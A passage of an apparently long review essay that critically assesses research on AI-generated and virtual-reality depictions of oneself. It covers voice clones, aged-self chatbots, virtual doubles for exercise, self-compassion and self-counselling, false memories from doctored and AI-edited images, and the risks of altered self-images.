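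People may name the most novel option when asked for a favourite, and the sessions were too short to measure learning. Nine learners thought the written corrections taught them best, and nine thought their own voice did. Learners also reported taking part less carefully with their own voice than with the corrections. A few preferred the neutral voice because they disliked their own or wanted to sound like the stranger, and one felt timid when she heard how far the improved version was from what she had said.

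The designers ran into the same problem of distance while building the system. When they gave a native speaker's fluent English the learner's tone of voice, learners often found it "too fluent" and had trouble recognising themselves. A clone made from an English sample kept the learner's accent. Park and colleagues chose a compromise, but they didn't measure how similar or how fluent each clone sounded. A better self has to be noticeably better and still pass for the user, and the right balance probably varies from person to person.

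*PresentCoach* (2025), which describes a tool for rehearsing talks, attributes users' motivation partly to hearing a model presentation in their own voice, because this makes the standard feel attainable. But the tool's users also got feedback from a separate AI coach, so their enthusiasm can't be credited to the voice alone.

Most of the evidence on mood is about whether people like using such systems. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested mental health chatbots with 180 people and found that one that imitated the user's own way of writing engaged them more than a generic counsellor did. Greater engagement doesn't show that users recovered, and the researchers treat novelty as an intended part of the experience. Results from He and colleagues suggest that novelty may not last much beyond a week, although the chatbot's designers hope that a clone that keeps adapting to its user would stay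 fresh.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InnerSelf*, describe a more ambitious system that detects distress in a user's speech and answers in the user's voice. If someone says "I'll never be good at this", it might reply "I can get better at this". They hadn't yet tested it on users. The best practical result they cite comes from alarms that reminded people of daily tasks in their own voice, which improved alertness and task completion. Those alarms used real recordings rather than clones, and reminding people of tasks is a more modest goal than changing how they feel about themselves, though perhaps a more promising one.

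### Meeting an older self

A realistic picture of an older self is meant to strengthen what psychologists call future self-continuity, the connection people feel to their future selves, rather than to demonstrate a skill. The idea is that people neglect their future because the person they will become feels like a stranger. A man of 30, for example, may put off paying into a pension because the man who would be poor at 70 seems like somebody else.

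In 2011, Hal Hershfield and his colleagues published work on using age-progressed images to get people to save more. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a newer trial that Hershfield also worked on, summarises later findings. People who saw realistic versions of their aged selves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for a monetary reward. Bank customers who saw an aged avatar of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. This is a relative increase, so if 5 customers in 100 would have contributed anyway, the avatar would raise that to just under 6. That might matter to a bank with a million customers, but seeing an aged avatar would not have changed most customers' decisions.

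Evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Albrecht and colleagues mention smartphone programmes that showed people their aged selves, with "trends" towards thinking more about the future three months later. Researchers often use that word when they can't rule out chance.

Later systems let people talk to the older self. About 15 minutes with the first version of Future You, a chatbot from the MIT Media Lab, reduced young adults' anxiety and negative emotions and made them feel closer to their future selves. The newer trial tested whether it also helps to see and hear the older self. Participants answered questions about their lives and hopes and uploaded a photo, which an image model aged by 30 years. A language model then wrote memories for the older self. Someone who hoped to teach biology, for example, would meet a retired teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass.

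Albrecht and colleagues randomly assigned 92 American adults aged 18 to 40 to four equal groups. Three groups talked to an AI version of their older self for about seven to ten minutes, through text, a cloned voice or a talking avatar. The fourth talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face. Compared with the neutral chatbot, all three versions made participants' future selves more vivid to them and strengthened future self-continuity. The effects of the three versions did not differ significantly.

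According to the paper's summary, the older selves also improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the neutral chatbot, but the main analysis doesn't support this. Motivation did rise by about half a point in the text and voice groups between the start and end of the session. But when the researchers compared the groups directly and adjusted for starting scores, they found no significant effect on motivation, anxiety, hope or any of the other emotions they measured. The remaining effects were that people could picture their older selves more clearly and felt closer to them, as might be expected after several minutes of conversation with a detailed version of that person.

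The trial also did not measure whether anyone saved more, studied harder or changed any other behaviour. A stronger sense of connection might change behaviour, and Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which people who feel closer to their future selves make better financial decisions. But that link may exist because people who are good at planning find it easier to imagine being old.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude from the similar results that text can substitute for an avatar. That may be right about the animation and the voice, although groups of 23 are too small to rule out a modest advantage for either. The results don't show that a picture is unnecessary, because the text group also saw the aged portrait. To find out what the face adds, researchers would need a group that talked to the same older self without seeing it. They have some reason to run that test, since Albrecht and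 colleagues also cite evidence that people find avatars with their own face more uncanny than avatars with a stranger's.

The format did affect what people talked about. Careers accounted for about half of the conversation in text, while people who heard or saw their older self spent more of the time on questions such as the meaning of life. The software has the least information for answering those questions. It can make a fair guess at how a face will look in 30 years, but it has no information about how a career or a marriage will turn out. This system based its answers on what users had said they hoped for.

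## What does virtual reality show about meeting your own double?

In virtual reality, students exercised more after watching a figure with their own face than after watching a stranger. Other experiments have helped people be kinder to themselves and think through personal problems. But participants in those experiments usually had to see themselves from inside another body, which a video on a phone can't offer.

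### Three experiences

Suppose a woman puts on a virtual reality headset and sees a figure with her face jogging on a treadmill across the room. The figure is her virtual double, and she watches it as she would watch another person.

If she instead looks down and sees a virtual body in place of her own, and its arm rises when she raises hers, she is inhabiting the body. She can usually see the rest of it in a virtual mirror. People in this position tend to feel that the body is theirs, which researchers call embodiment. They know that it isn't, but as Falconer, Slater and colleagues (2014) point out in *Embodying Compassion*, recognizing an illusion doesn't usually make it go away.

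Psychologists can produce a simpler version of this illusion with a rubber hand. They hide a person's real hand, put the rubber one on the table, and stroke both at the same time. According to Osimo, Pizarro and colleagues (2015), in *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud*, the rubber hand feels real to about 80% of people, sometimes within 15 seconds. The illusion fails if the strokes are out of time. In virtual reality, a virtual body that moves as the person moves replaces the matching strokes. The type of body can then affect the person. Osimo and colleagues cite experiments in which adults given a child's virtual body overestimated the size of objects, and white people given a dark-skinned one showed less implicit racial bias afterwards.

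Talking with oneself in virtual reality combines watching a double and inhabiting it. The woman sits in a virtual body that looks like hers and describes a problem to a counsellor. The system records her voice and movements, then moves her into the counsellor's body. From there she watches her double describe the problem and gives it advice. Then she returns to the body that looks like hers and listens to the advice she gave.

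Watching a generated video of oneself is most like watching a virtual double without controlling it, and control can change the double's effect. Scientific American's *Your Avatar, Your Guide* describes students who favoured a soft drink when a double they controlled wore its logo, but not when they could only watch the double.

### Watching yourself exercise

In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) ran three experiments with students at an American university. They photographed the students in advance, for what seemed to be an unrelated study. Software turned each student's photos into a three-dimensional head, which the researchers attached to a generic body of the same sex.

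In the first experiment, 63 students lifted two-pound weights 36 times, stood still for two minutes, and could then carry on or leave. One group saw a double that became 1% narrower with every lift and 1% wider with every three seconds of rest. These students did 16 further lifts on average, compared with 1.7 among students whose double never changed and 0.6 among those who saw an empty room. In a popular account, *Doppelgangers* (2012), Bailenson says the group exercised ten times longer than the controls. That ratio is about right for the number of lifts, but the difference was only about 14 lifts of a two-pound weight. The double also kept changing during the optional part, so some students may have continued just to see what would happen.

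The next experiment separated the effect of the face from that of the changing body. Fifty-three students marched on the spot while watching either their own double or a stranger of the same sex and a similar age. Some of the figures slimmed as the student exercised, and others got fatter as the student rested. Students who saw themselves did an average of 62 optional repetitions, and those who saw a stranger did 28, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Both groups saw the same bodily changes, so this is good evidence that seeing their own face led students to exercise more.

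Showing the double getting thinner and showing it getting fatter worked about equally well, though with so few students the study could have missed a real difference. Fox and Bailenson suggest that fear of gaining weight may have driven some of the exercise. If so, a developer could motivate users just as well with a body they dreaded as with one they wanted, and could not tell from the number of repetitions which users had exercised out of fear.

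The likenesses were poor by today's standards. On a five-point scale of resemblance, students rated their own doubles only 2.7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the strangers. Current tools would produce much closer likenesses, which might motivate people to exercise more or might just unsettle them more.

The third experiment was the closest of the three to seeing a video of oneself, because the students only watched. For just over five minutes, 73 students memorised numbers that flashed on a figure's chest, which kept them looking at the figure and disguised the purpose of the study. A day later, they reported how much they had exercised since.

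| Figure the students watched | Exercise reported over the next day |
|---|---|
| Their own double, running | 142 minutes |
| A stranger, running | 67 minutes |
| Their own double, standing about | 62 minutes |

An extra hour of exercise after five minutes of viewing would be remarkable, and the true effect is probably smaller. Fox and Bailenson relied on students' own reports and had no record of how much each one normally exercised, so the first group may have included more athletes. The answers also varied so much that the real advantage over watching a stranger could plausibly be anywhere from ten minutes to well over two hours. An average of more than two hours of exercise such as running and gym sessions in a single day sounds high, even for students in what the paper calls a health-oriented area. The groups did not differ in everyday activity such as walking, cycling and climbing stairs.

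### Why a double might motivate people

In his popular account, Bailenson attributes the effect to self-efficacy and says it rose in students who watched themselves exercise, but the researchers state in the original paper that they did not examine self-efficacy. Fox (2010) measured it in her dissertation, *The use of virtual self models to promote self-efficacy*. People who saw their doubles again exercised more than those who saw strangers, whether or not the stranger resembled them, but self-efficacy did not differ between the groups. Students presumably knew they could march on the spot, so they had little confidence to gain. A double might still raise confidence in a harder task.

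Another possibility is that seeing yourself run is exciting. Fox, Bailenson and Ricciardi measured skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal, in ten people as they watched running and idle figures. Arousal was highest when people watched their own double running or, oddly, a stranger standing idle. A sample of ten is too small to be conclusive, and brief excitement in the laboratory wouldn't easily explain a trip to the gym the next day.

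Fox's dissertation also compared virtual environments with mental practice, in which people imagine the exercise. Performance improved over time in all the groups. Mental practice is free and requires no photo of the user, so it is a fair standard for a self-depiction to beat.

### Watching yourself eat

The effects of a double on eating were less predictable. In *Virtual experiences, physical behaviors* (Fox, Bailenson and Binney, 2009), people watched a photorealistic double of themselves eat. According to Scientific American, 69 college and graduate students took part, and the double sat in front of a bowl of carrots and a bowl of chocolates. In one version, the double got fatter when it ate chocolate and slimmer when it ate carrots. In another, its body stayed the same. Each student then filled in a survey next to a real bowl of chocolates.

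Among the students, men who felt strong presence, the feeling of really being in the virtual place, were more likely than other men to copy the double and eat the sweets, while women who felt strong presence were less likely than other women to eat them. One woman who disliked carrots said "I liked watching myself get thinner" and that it made her want to eat more healthily.

According to Bailenson, Fox thinks the scene brought out stereotypes of men with big appetites and women on diets. Scientific American suggests instead that students reacted as if they were eating in company, when men tend to eat more than they do alone and women less. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether presence caused the difference. The researchers altered the double's body partly to make some people feel more present than others, but people who get absorbed in a virtual scene may be more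 suggestible in general.

In his popular account, Bailenson leaves out presence and says that men ate more after watching their double eat candy, while women ate less. Even this simpler finding is a problem for anyone designing a diet app, because the same clip could lead one user to eat more candy and another to eat less. If the second user already eats too little, eating less is the worse outcome.

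### Inhabiting a body of another size

Experiments in which people control a thinner or fatter body have also given mixed results. *Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors*, a scoping review, summarises a Taiwanese experiment with 76 people. Participants whose avatar was a thinner version of themselves chose less ice cream than those with an accurate avatar, by 0.35 standard deviations, and more often picked sugar-free drinks. These are fairly small effects on choices made in a laboratory.

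By contrast, van der Waal, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Proteus effect in the Context of Healthy Food Choices*, found no sign in three experiments that an overweight avatar made people shop less healthily. In one experiment, people who saw their overweight avatar from outside formed stronger intentions to eat well. The researchers suspected that the avatar had frightened participants, so they added a message about the health risks of obesity to the next experiment, but it made no difference. Participants shopped in a virtual supermarket on an ordinary screen. That may explain why the results differ from those obtained with headsets, and it makes the experiments more relevant to apps.

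A virtual body can change how large people think they are. *It is a matter of size* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who felt that a larger body was their own gave higher estimates of their size, while those with a slimmer body gave lower ones. This interests therapists because people with obesity or an eating disorder may perceive their bodies inaccurately. Researchers have built prototypes in which patients inhabit a photorealistic copy of themselves and adjust its weight. But a change in estimated size does not mean that a patient has recovered, and the estimate could move in the wrong direction. *Model of Illusions and Virtual Reality* notes a separate risk, that sexualised bodies might lead people to see themselves as objects.

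One recent treatment for eating disorders doesn't need the patient's likeness. ISPR's *Eating disorder treatment* (2026), an abridged newspaper story on a research society's website, describes patients who confront an avatar of their destructive inner voice. The avatar represents the illness, and the patient tries to banish it. In the story's original headline, a patient declares herself cured, which is encouraging but doesn't show how most patients fare.

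### Receiving your own kindness

Falconer, Slater and colleagues wanted to help people who are harsh on themselves. They recruited 43 female students who scored high for self-criticism. Each inhabited a virtual adult body and comforted a crying virtual child with memorised sentences. She told the child that it was all right to be upset, drew its attention to something soothing, and suggested remembering someone who was kind. Then 22 of the women moved into the child's body and watched the adult comfort them with their own recorded words and gestures. The other 21 watched the same replay from the side of the room.

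Self-compassion, on a scale from 15 to 105, rose from 40 to 51 among the women who had been in the child's body and stayed at about 43 among those who watched from the side. Self-criticism fell in both groups. It fell further in the first, but the difference could have been chance. People chosen for extreme scores often score closer to average the next time anyway, which may explain part of the fall in self-criticism but not why self-compassion rose in only one group.

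Both the adult and the child were stock characters, so the effect did not depend on the women's own faces. The voice, the gestures and the position of being comforted made the scene personal. The researchers couldn't tell whether the body receiving comfort had to be a child's.

*Embodying self-compassion within virtual reality and its effects on patients with depression* (Falconer, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) reports a later trial of the scene with 15 depressed patients. Each had three eight-minute sessions about a week apart. Their average score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell from 17.5 before treatment to 14.2 after the last session and 11.7 four weeks later. Nine patients improved by at least five points, which counts as a reliable change, and four of those nine fell below the usual threshold for concern.

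Without a control group, though, nobody can say how much of this was due to the sessions. Ten of the patients were taking antidepressants and seven were in therapy. A second questionnaire, about mood over the previous two days, showed no clear change at any point. The timing is also odd, since self-compassion rose by only 3 points during the treatment and by another 13 in the month after it. The sessions may have taken time to have an effect, or something else may have helped.

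A later review, *The Effects of Virtual Reality on Enhancement of Self-Compassion and Self-Protection*, found nine studies that measured self-compassion. It rose in seven, and the rise was statistically significant in five. These results are promising for virtual reality, but the studies used a variety of methods, including one that ran on a laptop, so not all of them tested body swapping.

### Asking yourself for advice

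People often give better advice to a friend than to themselves. Osimo and colleagues tried to use this by having men discuss a personal problem with a virtual Sigmund Freud, whom they also played. One man complained that his boss spoke to him rudely. As Freud, he suggested talking to the boss about it. Back in his own body, he replied that he had tried that. As Freud again, he raised the possibility that he had done something to upset the boss, which he may well have suspected already but had not said when speaking as himself.

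To test whether the counsellor had to be Freud, the researchers had 12 men do this twice, a week apart and with a different problem each time. The counsellor was Freud in one session and a second copy of the man himself in the other. Mood improved in both sessions, but more with Freud. The advantage of Freud was probably between 0.2 and 1.4 points on a nine-point happiness scale, and it could have been close to zero on a longer mood questionnaire. Another ten men had a Freud body that did not follow their movements. They felt much less that the body was theirs, and their happiness rose less, though the mood questionnaire showed no clear difference.

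The result is a problem for apps that offer advice from the user's own double. The men saw their double, but they benefited more when the adviser had someone else's face. A likeness may be more useful as the person with the problem, whom the user can look at from a distance, than as the adviser. But 12 men are limited evidence for this, and the benefit may be specific to Freud, a famous psychotherapist. An adviser who looked like a stranger or an older version of the user might help more or less than Freud did.

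Slater, Neyret and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of a virtual reality counselling paradigm using embodied self-dialogue*, tested whether swapping bodies made a difference. All 58 participants had a virtual body that looked like theirs and described a problem to Freud. Half then swapped between that body and Freud's for up to five exchanges, while the other half talked with a scripted Freud. Those who swapped reported more change and felt that the session had helped them more. Both results are participants' own opinions of an unusual experience. The scripted Freud was also a weak comparison, because he couldn't respond to the details of anyone's problem as a modern chatbot can. Comparing the swap with a good chatbot would be more useful now.

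Researchers have since adapted the method to other purposes. *Assessing the Clinical Efficacy of a Virtual Reality Tool* describes a version for people with obesity, who explain their goals to a counsellor while in a virtual body that looks like their own, then reply as the counsellor. This version draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that gets people to voice their own reasons for change. In the exercise study mentioned earlier, *self conversation with a sporting celebrity enhances later physical exercise*, a celebrity replaced Freud.

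### What the researchers supplied

Participants in these studies had preparation and supervision that someone who asks an app to let them meet their double does not get. The researchers compared viewpoints, bodies and kinds of conversation, and some of these made a difference. They did not compare sessions with and without these safeguards, so the case for each safeguard rests on clinical judgement.

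Three studies screened their volunteers. Osimo and colleagues asked each man to rate the distress his problem caused from 0 to 10, and turned away anyone who answered above 4. Slater and colleagues checked volunteers for psychosis and lost 11 of 69 to psychological issues or scheduling difficulties. The depression trial excluded people with psychotic disorders, people who were misusing drugs or alcohol, and those at high risk of self-harm or suicide. None of the excluded people went through the sessions, so nobody knows whether screening prevented any harm, and a developer whose users include such people can't take reassurance from the results. One depressed patient who passed screening still dropped out because she found it aversive to hear her own voice played back.

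Participants in Slater and colleagues' study also had a definite goal. A clinical psychologist helped each person describe their problem in one sentence, covering when it arose, what they felt, thought and did, and what they would like to do instead. Both groups had this help, so we don't know how much it contributed. But an AI system could easily copy it by asking the user for such a sentence before generating anything.

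Graded exposure comes from the treatment of phobias, where a patient faces a feared situation in steps of increasing difficulty. Falconer, Slater and colleagues call virtual reality exposure very effective for phobias and combat-related trauma, but in that treatment patients face the feared situation themselves. Scientific American describes how a double might go first, calmly ordering a drink in a crowded coffee shop while the anxious person watches. Someone afraid of public speaking could likewise watch their double address two colleagues before it faced a full hall. This seems a sensible way to begin, but the success of exposure therapy doesn't show that watching a double works, or that it has to proceed in steps. In the depression trial, which didn't use graded steps, patients first got used to the equipment and watched a video of a researcher doing the task, then repeated the same scene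 three times.

A psychologist helped Slater and colleagues' participants a week before the session, and during the session those who swapped bodies advised themselves. This limited role for therapists makes an unsupervised version more plausible, but it doesn't show that one would be safe, because the researchers were there to stop a session that went badly.

Falconer, Slater and colleagues debriefed their participants, and Slater and colleagues interviewed theirs a week later about whether anything had changed. A follow-up like this can show researchers that someone went home upset, which an app that only records how long people watched would miss. Following up may matter most with children, because some who watched their doubles swim with whales came to believe they had really done it.

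## Can a synthetic picture of yourself change what you remember?

In experiments, doctored pictures and videos of themselves have led people to believe that things happened to them that never did, and sometimes to seem to remember them. But the experimenters misled nearly all of those people about where the images came from. Someone who asks an AI system for a video of themselves knows it is synthetic, so the effect of watching it on their memory is much less clear.

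### How people tell a memory from a picture

A girl who remembers swimming with whales after watching her double do it in a headset did see the scene, but she is mistaken about where it came from. Judging whether a remembered scene comes from life, imagination or a picture is called source monitoring.

Requarth draws on the psychologist Marcia Johnson, who found that nothing in a memory marks it as real. People infer where a memory came from by what it is like. Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail and a clearer sense of place than imagined scenes or scenes from films. People also check a memory against what they know. A man who remembers strolling through Rome but knows he has never left Canada can conclude that he is thinking of a film.

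A realistic video of oneself can weaken all of these clues. It supplies the sensory detail, and if the scene is plausible, nothing the person knows rules it out. Watching it repeatedly makes it familiar. Research on imagination suggests that repetition matters. *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) cites an experiment in which people who imagined an event three or five times were more likely to remember it as real than people who imagined it once. Requarth adds that a user may eventually forget making a video but still remember what it showed.

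Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her research on false memories, gave Requarth an example from her own life. Her house burned down when she was in high school, and a magazine printed photographs of it. She has looked at them many times since and now remembers only what they show. The pictures seem to have replaced whatever else she once remembered, though this isn't a false memory, because the fire was real.

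Believing that something happened is different from remembering it. Most people believe they had a first birthday, but few remember it. People can also remember events they no longer believe happened. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) describes how the psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as an infant. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, yet he could still "remember" it. A synthetic depiction of a user could leave them with a false belief, a false memory or both.

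### The children who swam with whales

In the whale experiment, published in 2009, Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson randomly assigned 55 preschool and elementary-school children to do nothing in particular, imagine the event, watch a virtual version of another child, or watch a virtual version of themselves. They questioned the children beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

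Elementary-school children who watched their doubles formed more false memories than those who did nothing, but so did those who only imagined the event. Preschoolers were equally likely to form false memories in all four groups. The double's effect on the older children was less certain after five days, when it fell just short of statistical significance on a stricter test.

Popular accounts go further than this. In his 2012 article, Bailenson puts the number of elementary-school children at 60 and writes that more than half of those who saw their doubles still believed a week later that they had swum with whales. He contrasts them with children who saw somebody else's double. The summary of the original research reports that they differed from children who did nothing, but not from those who watched another child. If watching another child works about as well, the false memory doesn't depend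 on children seeing their own faces.

### A balloon ride that never happened

In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and Read (2002) got childhood photos of 20 students from their relatives and pasted each student into the basket of a hot-air balloon. The relatives had confirmed that no such ride took place. Each student then tried to remember the balloon ride and three real events.

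None of the students remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. The interviewer then reassured them that people often can't recall childhood events at first, and asked them to close their eyes and imagine the weather and the view over the side. They took the photos home and tried to remember a little more each night. By the third interview, one to two weeks later, four of the 20 had a clear false memory and six had a partial one.

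The often-repeated figure of 50% comes from these ten students. On average, they were only about 45% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 91% for the real events they recalled. Most of what they described was not in the photograph, so their imagination must have supplied much of it. In a replication by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, nearly half of participants also claimed to remember the fake event.

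Some researchers doubt that many of these reports are full memories. The best-known experiment of this kind used a written story to convince people they had once been lost in a shopping mall, and a 2023 replication found a false-memory rate of 35%. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of that replication that found no participant had formed a fully false memory. Many were describing real events or had expressed serious doubts. The reanalysis doesn't cover the balloon studies, but they also count partial memories, so their headline figures warrant the same caution.

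An AI video also lacks some of the persuasion used in these experiments. Participants typically hear that a parent has confirmed the event, according to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review. Someone who generates a picture of themselves in a balloon has no parent vouching for it and no interviewer urging them to try harder to remember.

A picture isn't necessarily the most effective way to implant a memory. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Garry and Wade in which a written description of the balloon ride produced more false images and memories than a doctored photo. Readers can fill in a description from their own lives, whereas a photo may contain a detail they know is wrong. In the later study, 53 people got both a description and a photo, a few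 days apart. Those who read the description first ended up with more false images and memories than those who saw the photo first. But at the first interview, when each person had seen only one of the two, the earlier advantage of descriptions did not reappear.

If descriptions are at least as powerful as photos, a chatbot that reminisces about invented events could distort memory without generating any pictures. Someone who types a detailed prompt and then watches the result also gets the description before the picture, which was the more effective order, but importantly, they know they made it up.

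### Doctored video of your own behaviour

People expect to have forgotten much of what they did at age five, so they can easily accept that they forgot a balloon ride. Nash and Wade tested whether people would also accept a false claim about something they had done earlier the same day. In each of two experiments, 30 students took a quiz, collecting fake money from a "bank" after a right answer and returning some after a wrong one. The researchers filmed them, then edited the video to replace a green tick on the computer screen with a red cross. In the edited video, the students appeared to take money they should have paid back.

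Two or three hours later, an experimenter accused the students of doing this. All heard that a video existed, but only half saw it. Nearly everyone signed a confession, perhaps to end an awkward conversation, so the researchers judged the students' real beliefs by their comments to a supposed fellow participant in the waiting room.

In the second experiment, researchers accused students of taking money on three occasions. Of the 15 who saw the video, 11 fully accepted that they had done it, compared with two of the 15 who only heard about it. In the first experiment, which involved a single offence, ten who saw the video and nine who only heard about it fully accepted that they had done it, although everyone who saw the video at least suspected that they were guilty.

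This is strong evidence of false belief but weak evidence of false memory. Only three of the 30 students who saw a video described how the mistake had happened. When asked whether they remembered the mistake, one student replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." The student was trusting the recording over their own memory, which is usually sensible.

Nash and Wade also suggest a link with video self-modeling. They cite researchers who found that disruptive children behaved better after watching videos of themselves with the outbursts cut out. Those researchers suggested that the videos work by changing what the children believe, and perhaps remember, about how they normally behave. If so, a distorted memory would be part of the treatment rather than a side effect. Nash and Wade consider their own results preliminary support for this idea, but those results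 come from students accepting a false accusation, which is poor evidence of how children respond to watching an hour of their own good behaviour.

### Pictures edited by AI

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI edits on 200 American adults, using 24 images chosen by the researchers rather than pictures of the participants. The images included a wedding, politicians shaking hands and views from a trip. Participants had two minutes to look through them, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw one of four versions of the set. In two versions, AI had altered half of the images, for instance by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether the bride had been smiling.

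| Version seen second | Average false memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original images | 2.3 |
| AI video made from original images | 2.8 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 |
| AI video made from AI-edited images | 4.6 |

The last group had 2.05 times as many false memories as the first. They were also more confident in them, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5. Animating the images without editing them made no clear difference. Younger people made slightly more errors, but a 30-year age gap corresponded to only about one false memory. Familiarity with AI filters had no clear effect.

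The doubling is real, but participants were recalling details of strangers' pictures that they had seen for about five seconds each. Changing a viewer's memory of whether a bride smiled is much easier than changing the bride's own memory. The experiment suggests that AI edits can blur people's memory of a photograph, which is worrying if the photograph is their main record of an event. It doesn't show that the edits can make people remember an experience they never had.

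### Do labels protect memory?

Every picture in the second set was labeled as enhanced, even in the group that saw the originals again. The false memories therefore arose despite the label, as Requarth notes. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no group without labels, so they can't tell whether the label reduced errors. The label was also vague, and a notice that AI had added the bride's smile might have worked better.

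Clark and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their participants watched videos of themselves. The researchers filmed 20 people copying an experimenter's 26 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table. They then doctored the footage so that each participant appeared to watch the experimenter perform two more actions. Since participants had copied everything they saw, the clips implied that they had performed these too. Two days later, participants watched the video twice and rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed, and how strongly they remembered, that they had performed each action. About four hours after that, the researchers revealed which clips were fake and asked for the ratings again.

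| Action | Belief before and after the correction | Memory before and after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.2, then 6.5 | 7.3, then 6.5 |
| Only suggested by the fake clips | 5.9, then 2.6 | 5.8, then 3.7 |
| Neither performed nor suggested | 2.2, then 2.8 | 2.3, then 2.6 |

After the correction, people believed in the fake actions no more strongly than in actions nobody had suggested. But they still had a stronger sense of remembering the fake ones, much as Piaget still remembered his kidnapper. Ratings of the real actions also fell a little, so learning about the fakes may have made people doubt genuine memories.

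A user of an AI system knows that the video is synthetic before watching it, whereas these participants learned this about four hours afterwards. Knowing beforehand should do even more to prevent false belief. Whether it also stops the scene from feeling like a memory remains untested, and the results from Clark and colleagues are a reason not to assume so. Advance warnings do have limits when people judge somebody else, although that is different from remembering one's own life. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports experiments in which viewers decided whether a man was guilty of a crime, and the fake videos still influenced people who had been warned.

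A label may be more useful later than on the day the user makes the video, when they already know it is synthetic. If they come across the clip among their holiday videos five years later and have forgotten, a visible mark could remind them. An invisible watermark would help only if they already had doubts and knew how to check.

### What Sora users noticed

Requarth's interviews come closest to evidence about ordinary use. Andrew Deutsch had made a Sora video of himself scaling Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said.

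After watching herself look out over a futuristic city, Elena Piech could describe the space as though she had stood in it. The apartments in the sitcom *Friends*, which she was watching at the time, seemed flat to her by comparison. After seeing the video of herself jet-skiing with Deutsch, she felt to some extent that they had spent time together.

Neither of them believed that these things had happened. Like the participants in Clark and colleagues' study after the correction, they had traces of a memory that they knew to be false. Loftus told Requarth that someone who sees a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison may have a weird feeling but will know that they have never been there. Implausibility protects people from believing in the scene, but Deutsch's experience suggests that it may not prevent the weird feeling.

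Ordinary synthetic scenes are harder to recognize later as invented than fantastical ones. The videos set in her own apartment unsettled Piech more than the fantasies did. If someone watches a clip of themselves having dinner at home with friends, nothing in it would help them rule out a few years later that the dinner happened.

Two people's impressions can't show how common these experiences are. Both work with animation or virtual reality and had thought hard about what they were seeing, and Deutsch is a friend of Requarth's. Users who noticed nothing strange had no reason to say so. Requarth also explains the experiences in terms of particular brain regions, but nobody measured either user's brain activity.

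No published controlled study seems to have tested whether adults who watch AI video of themselves later remember the events in it. Requarth calls the subject "uncharted territory". The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes studies of belief, but these are largely about misinformation and public figures. The four-week fitness experiment could have tested memory, since people watched themselves on another body every day, but it measured only their exercise and motivation. A proper test would have some people generate and watch everyday scenes of themselves while others watched a stranger or only wrote the prompt. Months later, researchers would ask them, in separate questions, what they believed had happened and what they remembered.

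Piech thought of a problem such a test would miss. While her partner was away for two months, she considered making videos of the two of them together. She decided against it because she realised she might start referring to shared experiences that her partner had never seen.

### Editing your own past

Many people would rather improve a real memory than invent one. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to bring personal photos from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with AI. For each photo, participants considered whether they wanted to change it to reflect how they had felt, to share it, to display it, or to match what they remembered.

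Participants cared more that a picture felt true to the experience than that it was accurate. They readily changed the surroundings, accepted plausible changes to bodies and clothes, and generally treated faces as off limits. Editing a photograph this way is reasonable, because a warmer, brighter version may be a better reminder of a wonderful evening than a dim snapshot, and the person editing it deceives nobody.

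People may later forget what they changed in a picture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that editing can lose information and shift what people recall, but they interviewed participants in a single session and did not test their memory later. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people who edit their own photos may eventually forget having done so, and recommend studying it. Their figures also suggest that altering the surroundings is not especially safe. False memories about the environment rose from about 10% of answers with the original images to 33% with video made from edited ones, a proportionally larger increase than the rise from 19% to 45% for details of people.

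Pataranutaporn and colleagues also see possible benefits in changing memories on purpose. A therapist might soften a picture connected with a traumatic event, or a nervous speaker might edit a photo of an old speech to give herself a more confident posture. They didn't test either idea. The speaker might approach her next talk with more confidence, but she might also prepare less, having forgotten how badly the last one went. If she kept the original photo next to the edited one, she could at least check her memory against it.

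## Who is harmed by seeing an altered self?

Editing a picture of yourself can change how you feel about your body and what you remember of the past. The best evidence of harm concerns pictures that make people look slimmer. Pictures that flatter the face have sometimes made women feel better, at least briefly. Nearly all the experiments involved ordinary adults, mostly women. There is hardly any experimental evidence on the people a doctor would worry about most, such as those with anorexia or a history of psychosis, only clinical reasoning and the occasional personal account.

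### Comparing yourself with yourself

People judge their looks partly by comparing themselves with others, and seeing someone more attractive can raise or lower that judgement. *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021) describes a contrast effect, in which a woman notices how far she falls short and rates herself lower, and an assimilation effect, in which she sees herself as similar to the attractive person and rates herself higher. *Beware to compare* (Heger and Ehrenberg, 2025) draws on a theory in which the outcome depends partly on whether she is looking for similarities or differences.

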